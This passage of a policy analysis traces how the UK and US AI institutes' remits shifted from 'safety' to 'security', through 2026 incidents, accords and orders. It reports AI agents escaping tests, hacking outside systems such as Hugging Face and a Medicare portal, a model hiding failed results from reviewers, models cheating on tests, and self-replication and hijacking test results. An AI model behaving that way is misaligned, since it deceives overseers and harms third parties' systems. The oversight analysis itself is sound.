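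At first the AI Safety Institute took social harms seriously. It had only 23 technical researchers when it announced that it had recruited Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, as research director for societal impacts, the area that included biased outputs. In one early test for bias, the institute's researchers asked a language model for careers advice for imaginary teenagers and found that the advice varied with the teenagers' family background.

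### Two explanations on the same day

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. He explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee and a written statement to Parliament.

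In the letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also set up a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

He ruled out two subjects, bias and freedom of speech, and said the department was dealing with them through other programmes. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a small competition that opened in 2023, before the institute existed, and funded tools to reduce bias in particular uses of AI, such as hiring and healthcare. The other was work on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. The government therefore continued to work on bias, but neither programme had the institute's access to unreleased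 frontier models.

Freedom of speech is a strange subject to rule out, because Sunak had not asked the institute to work on it. The closest item in the 2023 remit was misinformation. Kyle probably meant to reassure people who see official action against false content, rather than the content itself, as the danger, but he did not say whether research on misinformation would stop.

Near the end of both texts, Kyle also included risks from "the models themselves". He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which uses the phrase "loss of control", though he didn't use it himself.

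| | Remit of 2023 | Kyle's letter and statement of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure and bias | Bias named | Bias ruled out; other failures not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Named as the most extreme risk | Included as risks from "the models themselves" |
| Misuse | Named | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| Attack on the system | Tests of safeguards and security | Not listed; partner bodies work on it |
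| Deployment harm | Misinformation and other impacts on society | Freedom of speech ruled out; safe adoption left to the department |

It is unclear where ordinary failures other than bias belong. If a chatbot mistakenly gives a patient dangerous advice, nobody has committed a crime or lost control of the model, and the error need not involve discrimination. The department's work on assurance might cover such a case, but Kyle did not say whether it does.

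The two texts also differ on whether the institute's focus had changed. In the letter, Kyle wrote that the institute "will not focus on" bias, which sounds like a decision about the future. In the statement, he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities staff had "always focused on".

### The critics and the reply

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He thought this could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed, including some that ministers had promised to tackle through the institute, and that it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for them. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, also thought the government had downgraded ethics.

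Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker of the AI Now Institute in New York had argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that policymakers' concern about AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons draws attention away from what armed forces already do with commercial models, such as analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Those models may contain personal data, and adversaries can tamper with them. On this view, Kyle's list is too narrow even as a list of security risks, because it concentrates on criminals and hostile outsiders and omits the state's own use of AI.

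The government's reply, in Kyle's statement, was that the institute had always worked on security. The Bletchley summit, where the government launched the institute, had also set bias aside, which is good evidence for this claim. But Sunak had publicly promised work on bias, and the institute had appointed a research director whose area included it. Birtwistle was right about the promise, but whether he was right about the institute's actual work depends on what its researchers were doing before and after February 2025.

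### What the researchers worked on

The institute published its first large set of test results in May 2024. It had tested five unnamed language models for knowledge of chemistry and biology, hacking skills, the ability to act as agents, and resistance to jailbreaks, and found all five easy to jailbreak. Late in 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, mainly for biological, cyber and software development abilities. Neither round included bias as a category, so the published tests had narrowed months before the name changed.

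Work on loss of control was growing at the same time. In January 2025, a month before the renaming, researchers at the institute and at Redwood Research, an American nonprofit, published an outline of a "control safety case". Such a case is a structured argument that an AI agent could not do serious damage even if it tried, because monitoring and other safeguards would stop it.

The institute published a new research agenda in May 2025, three months after the renaming. Three of its areas were about misuse: cyberattacks, dangerous science and crime. It also had areas on autonomous systems, AI's influence on people, and the resilience of society, but none on bias. The remedies it listed were alignment, control of systems that might be misaligned, and safeguards against misuse.

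RepliBench, a set of tests that the institute released in April 2025, illustrates its work on autonomous systems. It covers the steps a model would have to complete to copy itself without permission: obtaining computing power and its own weights, installing the weights on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. The institute's researchers found that the best models could do many of the tasks, such as renting a server or copying weights out of a poorly protected system. The models struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably, so the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. By the end of the year, the institute reported success rates of around 60% on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023.

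Research on AI's effects on society continued in a different form. In 2025 the institute's researchers and university colleagues published experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain on how well chatbots change political opinions. Methods that made a chatbot more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. This was in effect research on misinformation, though not labelled as such, and the government published no objection to it on grounds of free speech. The institute also surveyed people in Britain about emotional reliance on AI and found that about a third had used it for emotional support or company in the previous year.

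The seven example areas now on the AI Security Institute's website follow the same pattern. Three are largely about loss of control. "Alignment" concerns how reliably systems behave as intended. "Control" concerns how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned. "Autonomy" covers whether AI can do its own AI research, copy itself, manipulate people and evade attempts to control it. The other four are cyber misuse, safeguards, human influence and societal resilience. A biased answer could count as a failure of alignment, but the institute does not mention bias.

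Bias left the institute's remit, while loss of control stayed and became more prominent. Researchers did more work on crime and also more on systems that misbehave unprompted. If they had been guided by the ordinary meaning of "security", they would probably have moved towards hackers and criminals and away from misbehaving systems. Their work fits the wording of Kyle's letter much better than it fits the institute's new name. But the letter may only have described an existing plan, since both trends began in 2024.

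Another explanation, which this case cannot rule out, is that AI improved very quickly over the same period. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's estimates of how fast the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone was doubling. It was doubling every eight months, then every five months or less by February 2026, and faster still with the strongest models since. Researchers had little reason to test whether a model could copy itself when it could barely use a computer. They might have taken up the subject at the same time whatever the institute was called.

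No institute with similar staff and access to models kept "safety" in its name, so there is no proper comparison for the British institute. In July 2026, Japan's institute, which kept its name, added tests of whether people can observe and control agents. This suggests that better AI prompts such work under either label, but the comparison is weak because the Japanese institute mainly coordinates other agencies and publishes guides. It is also impossible to know how much work on bias the British institute would have done if Kyle had not ruled it out.

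### Loss of control and the cyber bill

In July 2026, OpenAI agents communicated through an unauthorised message board during a test, escaped its limits and hacked Hugging Face. In September, Chi Onwurah, the science committee chair who had received Kyle's letter, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what the incident meant for "the UK's AI safety framework", which reporting rules applied, and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

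On 12 October, ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules around it. The changes would better protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government warned that a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it usually prepares for.

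This is a clear case of loss of control entering policy through a security law. A cyber bill was already before Parliament, so ministers could act sooner than if they had written a separate AI act. But the bill suits loss of control poorly in one respect, because its duties apply to providers of essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, which must report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an agent got into a hospital's records during an ordinary research task, the hospital would probably have to report the intrusion once it noticed. The agent's developer might know about the intrusion first, but the bill would not obviously require the developer to tell anyone.

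The October plan could help with this, because the government also promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. An agent that breaks out of a test but is caught before it harms a hospital may reveal more about loss of control than a successful attack by criminals. Ministers have not said whether developers would have to report such cases. The amendment that the prime minister's office announced seven weeks later, on 30 November, instead concerned a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

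### The letter of 29 November

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out their concerns to Burnham, who had taken office in July. The next day he read passages from the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees.

The directors start their argument with AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two of the figures they used. Anthropic said that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

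As AI takes over more of this work, development could speed up and leave people less time to assess each new model. People could also become less able to monitor the systems, since AI would be doing more of the work that humans used to do and check. The directors concluded that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but they were "highly uncertain" about this and about whether AI will ever build better AI with no human involvement.

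They were more definite about the remedies and, according to Faisal, told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

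Some of the evidence came from the institute's own tests. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, which makes the concealment harder to interpret and is a problem for the institute's testing in general.

A body that studies a danger has some interest in stressing it, but the directors hedged their main conclusion heavily. Their letter is also the best evidence that the institute still treats loss of control as central, 21 months after a minister put "security" in its name. The directors used both words, writing of "AI safety and security techniques".

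### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

Burnham used the hearing to propose an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027, and he wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four guardrails as the starting point:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
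2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail covers risk from the system itself, whether from ordinary failure or loss of control, and the fourth covers misuse. The second and third are methods of supervision, which would work for any kind of harm. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the hearing, Burnham adds that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. None of the four guardrails mentions bias, though a strict reading of "AI does what we want" could include it.

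Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised that the institute would publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. In its Budget, the government had committed another £500 million to frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services.

The government's vocabulary has moved back towards that of 2023. The prime minister's office wrote of putting "AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda", although the institute it relies on no longer has "safety" in its name. Nobody announced a new definition, and ministers don't seem to see a contradiction. Narayan's speech on the October plan was called *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The government now seems to use "safety" and "security" almost interchangeably when the subject is loss of control.

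An agreement would have to include the countries where the leading developers are. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The general principle of human control may be easy to agree on, since according to China, Xi and Trump had already agreed to it in Shenzhen. Independent checks would be harder to agree on, because they would give outsiders access to models that both governments regard as national assets.

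Time is another difficulty, because the leaders' summit in Manchester is not until November 2027 and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long to act. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, notes that Burnham's first four months in office suggest his timetable could shift a great deal.

### Testing by consent

None of these announcements changed the institute's legal powers, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Kyle told it in 2025 to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", but only the open ones are available without permission. Researchers could download and test Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August 2026 without the company's approval. They need the developer's agreement to test a closed model before its release, and the developer can decide when to give it. Google, for example, shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute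 in 2025 only after releasing it to the public, according to Time.

In the October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present task with the creation of Britain's factory inspectorate in 1833. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison supports his point that expertise matters as much as legislation. The institute has over a hundred technical experts, while the inspectorate began with four inspectors, though those inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills.

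In November 2024, before the renaming, Kyle said the government would legislate to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and would turn the institute into an independent body. No such law had followed by December 2026. Burnham's third guardrail would instead give the institute a firmer basis through an international agreement, but for now his government is asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluations. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight.

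## The United States before and after its institute changed name

The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, four months after the British one did. The effect of the name change alone is harder to tell in the United States because it also had a new president, while Britain's government stayed the same. Officials dropped discrimination as a subject and added Chinese models, while tests for dangerous capabilities continued. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computers, the administration got six companies to promise to monitor their models' "alignment", but no agency is responsible for enforcing that promise.

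### The 2023 order and the first institute

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Its scope was very wide. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the order's entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination, disruption to jobs, competition and innovation among its subjects.

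The definition of a "dual-use foundation model" was the most important passage for risks from AI systems themselves. It covered large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to produce, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies training such models had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Until officials set a different threshold, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the figure South Korea later adopted.

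Reporting was compulsory because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry. But a company could report that its model had deceived testers and still release it. The department had proposed a detailed reporting rule but had not finished it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called the earlier policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

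The AI Safety Institute began in the same week as the 2023 order, inside the standards agency NIST. The Commerce Department wanted it to develop standards for safety, security, testing and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to test for new risks. In May 2024 the institute published a strategy based on two premises, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute never had the power to inspect a company, but OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements in August 2024 that gave it access to their models.

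### From Paris to the Action Plan

Vice-President JD Vance gave the new administration's view at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", though he added that this did not mean abandoning every safety concern. The speech had no legal effect, but NIST's documents soon reflected the same shift.

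In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent a revised research agreement to the institute's consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and other partners. NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and now asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". It also removed tasks on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin, and asked one working group for testing tools that would strengthen America's position in AI.

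The instruction applied to the institute's partners, not to its own tests, and it did not prohibit anyone from studying deception or loss of control. But it would have given a university team less reason to offer the consortium such work. The change on bias was clearer. The old agreement had encouraged research on models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth, while the new one kept the word "bias" but used it in a political sense.

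In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new tasks were to:

1. Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
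3. Compare American AI with that of adversaries, and track the adoption of foreign systems.
4. Look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert, malicious behaviour.
5. Develop and run evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.
6. Represent American interests abroad, including against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

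Loss of control is not on this list. The fourth task comes closest, since a model that deceives its operators is behaving covertly, but that task concerns adversaries' models. The word "demonstrable" could also have excluded loss of control in 2025, when most of the evidence for it came from laboratory experiments. The evidence is stronger now that agents have broken into real systems, so CAISI could study the problem today without any change to the list.

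The following month, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which treats technological dominance as a matter of national security. According to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's clear message is that regulation must not stifle innovation. Yet the plan has a section on three research goals: explaining why a model produces a particular output (interpretability), keeping systems within limits that people set (control), and making them withstand attack (robustness).

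In that section, the White House accepts that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that this makes their behaviour hard to predict. Its main concern is that the armed forces can't rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake. It recommends two projects that many researchers would call AI safety work. One is a research programme led by the Pentagon's DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, and the other is a hackathon in which academics would look for faults in AI systems.

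The plan also directs NIST to publish guidelines that help agencies test their own AI systems, and makes CAISI the lead body for testing frontier models for national security risks. The risks it lists are cyberattacks, weapons and new security vulnerabilities, but not loss of control. An official could therefore treat control as a research subject without including it in tests of new models.

The plan also covers bias, in its new sense. The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. A companion order requires agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Accuracy is an ordinary safety requirement, so the government's purchasing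 rules kept part of the earlier safety agenda.

### What the agency tested

Before the change of president, the institute's best-known tests were those it ran jointly with Britain on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. These tests already left out bias.

Before its name changed, the institute had also started work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. In January 2025, three days before Trump took office, it reported new attacks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one.

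CAISI's first major evaluation, in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. On the hijacking tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. The old institute had not tested political content in its published evaluations. CAISI later evaluated a model from Moonshot.

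The additions closely match the new task list, but DeepSeek's rise to fame in January 2025 could also explain the timing. The institute would probably have wanted to test DeepSeek's models under its old name too, though it might not have tested them for political narratives.

CAISI continued to work with American developers. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a hijacking attack, they could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user. But while the institute had published long reports on American models in late 2024, it published none in 2025. CAISI published its detailed results on Chinese models, while developers mentioned its tests of American models in their own documents. Readers therefore learned more about the faults of Chinese models, whatever CAISI was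 finding in American ones.

Some of the later work concerned systems that misbehave without an attacker. In late 2025 CAISI staff described how models had cheated on its tests, for example by searching the internet for published solutions to hacking exercises. In January 2026 the agency asked the public for advice on securing AI agents and listed three sources of danger: hostile inputs, models that someone had tampered with, and models that do harm without an attacker because they exploit loopholes in their instructions or pursue misaligned objectives.

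The third source of risk is the AI system itself. CAISI could include it under a security heading because a rogue agent can do the same damage to files and networks as a hacker. But that heading would not obviously cover an agent that gives a patient dangerous advice without breaching any system.

Work on discrimination and synthetic content was cut back the most among the subjects in the old institute's remit. The tests for weapons and cyber abilities continued, and so did the work on agents, which later grew into a programme on standards. The agency also kept studying misaligned agents, which one would not expect if the new name had determined its work.

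### The order of June 2026

The administration returned to testing models before release in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had planned to sign an order in May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. A draft would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days, while the signed version allows up to 30. The news site PPC Land calls the order's logic "structurally identical" to that of the review Trump had abolished, because in both cases officials see powerful models before the public does.

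The similarity is real, but the two orders differ on which models count and on whether companies have a choice. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has three steps:

1. Several departments develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
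3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

Biden's definition included deception and the evasion of human control. Trump's includes only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was good at deceiving its operators but poor at hacking. The two abilities may often occur together, since a model that can break into a server can also use that ability to escape a test. But the NSA has no instruction to check whether a model tries to escape.

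The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It doesn't name CAISI. The departments must consult NIST's director, among other officials, but the NSA makes the decision.

Another section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer", including through agents. This would work against a criminal who sends an agent to steal data, but it would be poorly suited to that month's Medicare break-in, because the main federal law on computer crime generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would fit that case better.

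### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The order gives the new term the existing legal meaning of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.

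Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The deadline fell on about 28 November. No new definition seems to have been published by 6 December, when *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still cited the old one. Kratsios may have sent the president a draft without publishing it. Either way, only Congress can change the statute.

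Agencies have mostly complied, but many pages mix the terms. Giella found that the State Department called one programme its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then wrote "AI" four times further down the page. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

The change matters for safety because researchers and companies already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and much of the concern about loss of control is about such systems. In federal usage, the term now also covers spam filters. Under the president's definition, the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for would apply to every AI system in the country. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to keep the older, narrower meaning.

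A search for "AI safety" in American documents will return fewer results after September 2026 even if nothing else has changed, which is a further problem for anyone counting words.

### The accord and the task force

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The December commitments list SpaceX in place of xAI. By the time of the accord, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed serious incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from tests and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

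The accord has four layers. First, each company monitors the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also make sure its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the text. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

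If the accord had been in force when OpenAI's agent set out to study spending on medicines, the first layer should have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal, or at least detected the intrusion. If the monitoring had failed, the internal team or the auditor might have discovered the weakness, and the board committee would have had to make sure someone fixed it. None of the four layers would have required anyone to tell Australia.

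The accord included no dates. The companies and the administration agreed on some in December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Layer | What each company has agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
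| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors can therefore start work a month before the standards have to exist, and the standards will be the companies' own. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, represents the administration in these talks. It is led by Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

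In 2023 a standards agency in the Commerce Department was central to American work on AI risk. Now an intelligence official leads the task force and the NSA decides which models are covered. They can use classified information, which helps in assessing threats from weapons and cyberattacks. But intelligence agencies usually publish little, so outside researchers may find the results harder to check than the institute's early reports.

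### Did dropping "safety" mean dropping the risk?

Sorting the main texts by type of risk gives a different picture from searching them for "safety".

| | Order of 2023 | CAISI's tasks, 2025 | Action Plan, 2025 | Order of June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure and bias | Discrimination | Absent | Unpredictability; ideological bias | Absent | General terms only |
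| Loss of control | Evading human control | Absent | Research on control | Absent | Alignment; unintended hacking |
| Misuse | Weapons, cyberattacks | Weapons, cyberattacks | Weapons, cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Biological, chemical and cyber threats |
| Attack on the system | Protection of model weights | Security of AI systems | Robustness, secure design | Theft of intellectual property | Absent |
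| Deployment harm | Jobs, privacy | Absent | Jobs | Absent | Absent |
| Duty on developers | To report | None | None | None | None in law |

The administration did adopt measures against risks from AI systems themselves. The Action Plan called for research on control, the 2026 national security memorandum told agencies to prioritise controllability, and CAISI asked how to guard against misaligned agents. The accord goes further than any of these because it covers what companies do with their own models, including during training. As written, it has no exemption for unreleased models, unlike China's 2023 rules and Brazil's bill.

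The old arrangements were also mostly voluntary. The first institute tested models only with the developers' consent. In July 2023 seven companies promised Biden that they would have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The accord is more detailed than those promises about who checks whom, and its December dates make it easier to see whether a company is late. The duty to report was the only clearly compulsory measure that the country lost.

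Another advantage of the accord is speed, since the companies signed within weeks of the worst disclosures, while Australia's new laws are not due until 2027. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks saw the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

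A critic would reply that each company writes its own standards, chooses its own auditor and reports to its own board. Companies can keep secret any dangerous faults they find, and they face no fines for missing deadlines. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, much as he had in Paris.

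The record of the 2023 promises partly supports the critic. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all made the promises and later reported that models had reached beyond their tests. But the promises were mainly about testing products before release, and in these cases the testing itself went wrong. The cases are better evidence that voluntary promises leave gaps than that companies ignore their promises.

The Federal Trade Commission might serve as a weak enforcer under existing law. It can act against deceptive business practices, which could include advertising audits that a company had never commissioned. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the commission in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force. Enforcement by the commission would discourage false claims about the accord, but would do nothing about an honest company with low standards.

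California has a stronger tool, a 2025 law on frontier AI that requires large developers to report certain critical incidents to the state. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Medicare break-in, which hurt nobody physically, might not count as a critical incident. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the federal government has tried to weaken state enforcement without creating its own.

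The critic is wrong that federal officials are ignoring the risk. They plainly know about it, and they wrote "alignment" into an agreement with the companies that matter most even after dropping "safety". But the critic is right about protection, because people outside those companies have little reason to rely on the accord until somebody other than the companies can see the audits. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could keep most of the wording, but it would need to add an agency that receives the auditors' reports and a penalty for companies that ignore them.

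## Whether budgets, staff and grants follow the definitions

The published figures suggest that funding depends only loosely on definitions. Eight months after putting "security" in its institute's name, the British government planned a slight cut to the institute's budget. A year later, after AI agents had broken into outside computers, it increased the planned funding by half. The definition had not changed in between. Several governments with broader definitions of AI safety have set aside very little for it. Definitions more clearly affect the wording of grant calls and contracts, where they determine who can apply and for what.

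### How a definition could direct money

A definition could affect spending in four steps.

1. *Remit.* Officials write the definition into an agency's charter, and managers turn down projects that fall outside it. After Peter Kyle ruled out bias in 2025, a researcher at the British institute would have struggled to get approval for a large study of biased lending.
2. *Host ministry.* A government that thinks of AI safety as cybersecurity will tend to give the work to whichever ministry handles cyber incidents. The work then competes for money with that ministry's older programmes.
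3. *Skills.* Managers hire for the remit. An institute that worries about weapons needs biologists and hackers, while one that worries about discrimination needs social scientists and lawyers. These people go on to propose the projects they know how to do, so early hiring can influence the work for years.
4. *Grants.* The definition determines which outside researchers can apply. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems, which excluded research on adversaries, had about $20 million to give out.

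In 2025, for example, the European Union's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six lots. Four of the lots matched the four risks that developers must always assess under the Code of Practice, including loss of control. A research group could therefore bid for public money specifically to study loss of control. However, the Code and the tender date from the same year and involved the same office, so both may reflect what its officials already cared about.

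If definitions only label choices that governments make for other reasons, budgets should jump after an alarming incident or a change of minister, but change little when the wording changes. Spending also depends on access to companies' models, because an institute can't spend its testing budget on a closed model that the developer won't share.

### Does capability testing displace safety engineering?

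Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have replaced the engineering meaning of safety with a much weaker one, a change they call "safety revisionism". They worry mainly about military use.

In traditional safety engineering, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology in a particular use. Engineers turn that into a numerical threshold, then show that the system meets it where it will operate. On one common four-level scale, a protective system at the lowest level may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%.

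Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as help plan a cyberattack. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI developers now present these tests, along with alignment work, as evidence of safety, although nobody outside the industry has agreed on an acceptable level of risk. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

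Suppose a ministry wants a language model to decide when to shut off a gas pipeline. A safety engineer might calculate that the system must fail no more than once in every 1,000 emergencies, and would test it on that pipeline. A capability test might show that the model can't write dangerous malware, which is useful to know but irrelevant to the pipeline. If officials accepted that result as proof of safety, they would no longer be holding the system to any limit on how often it fails.

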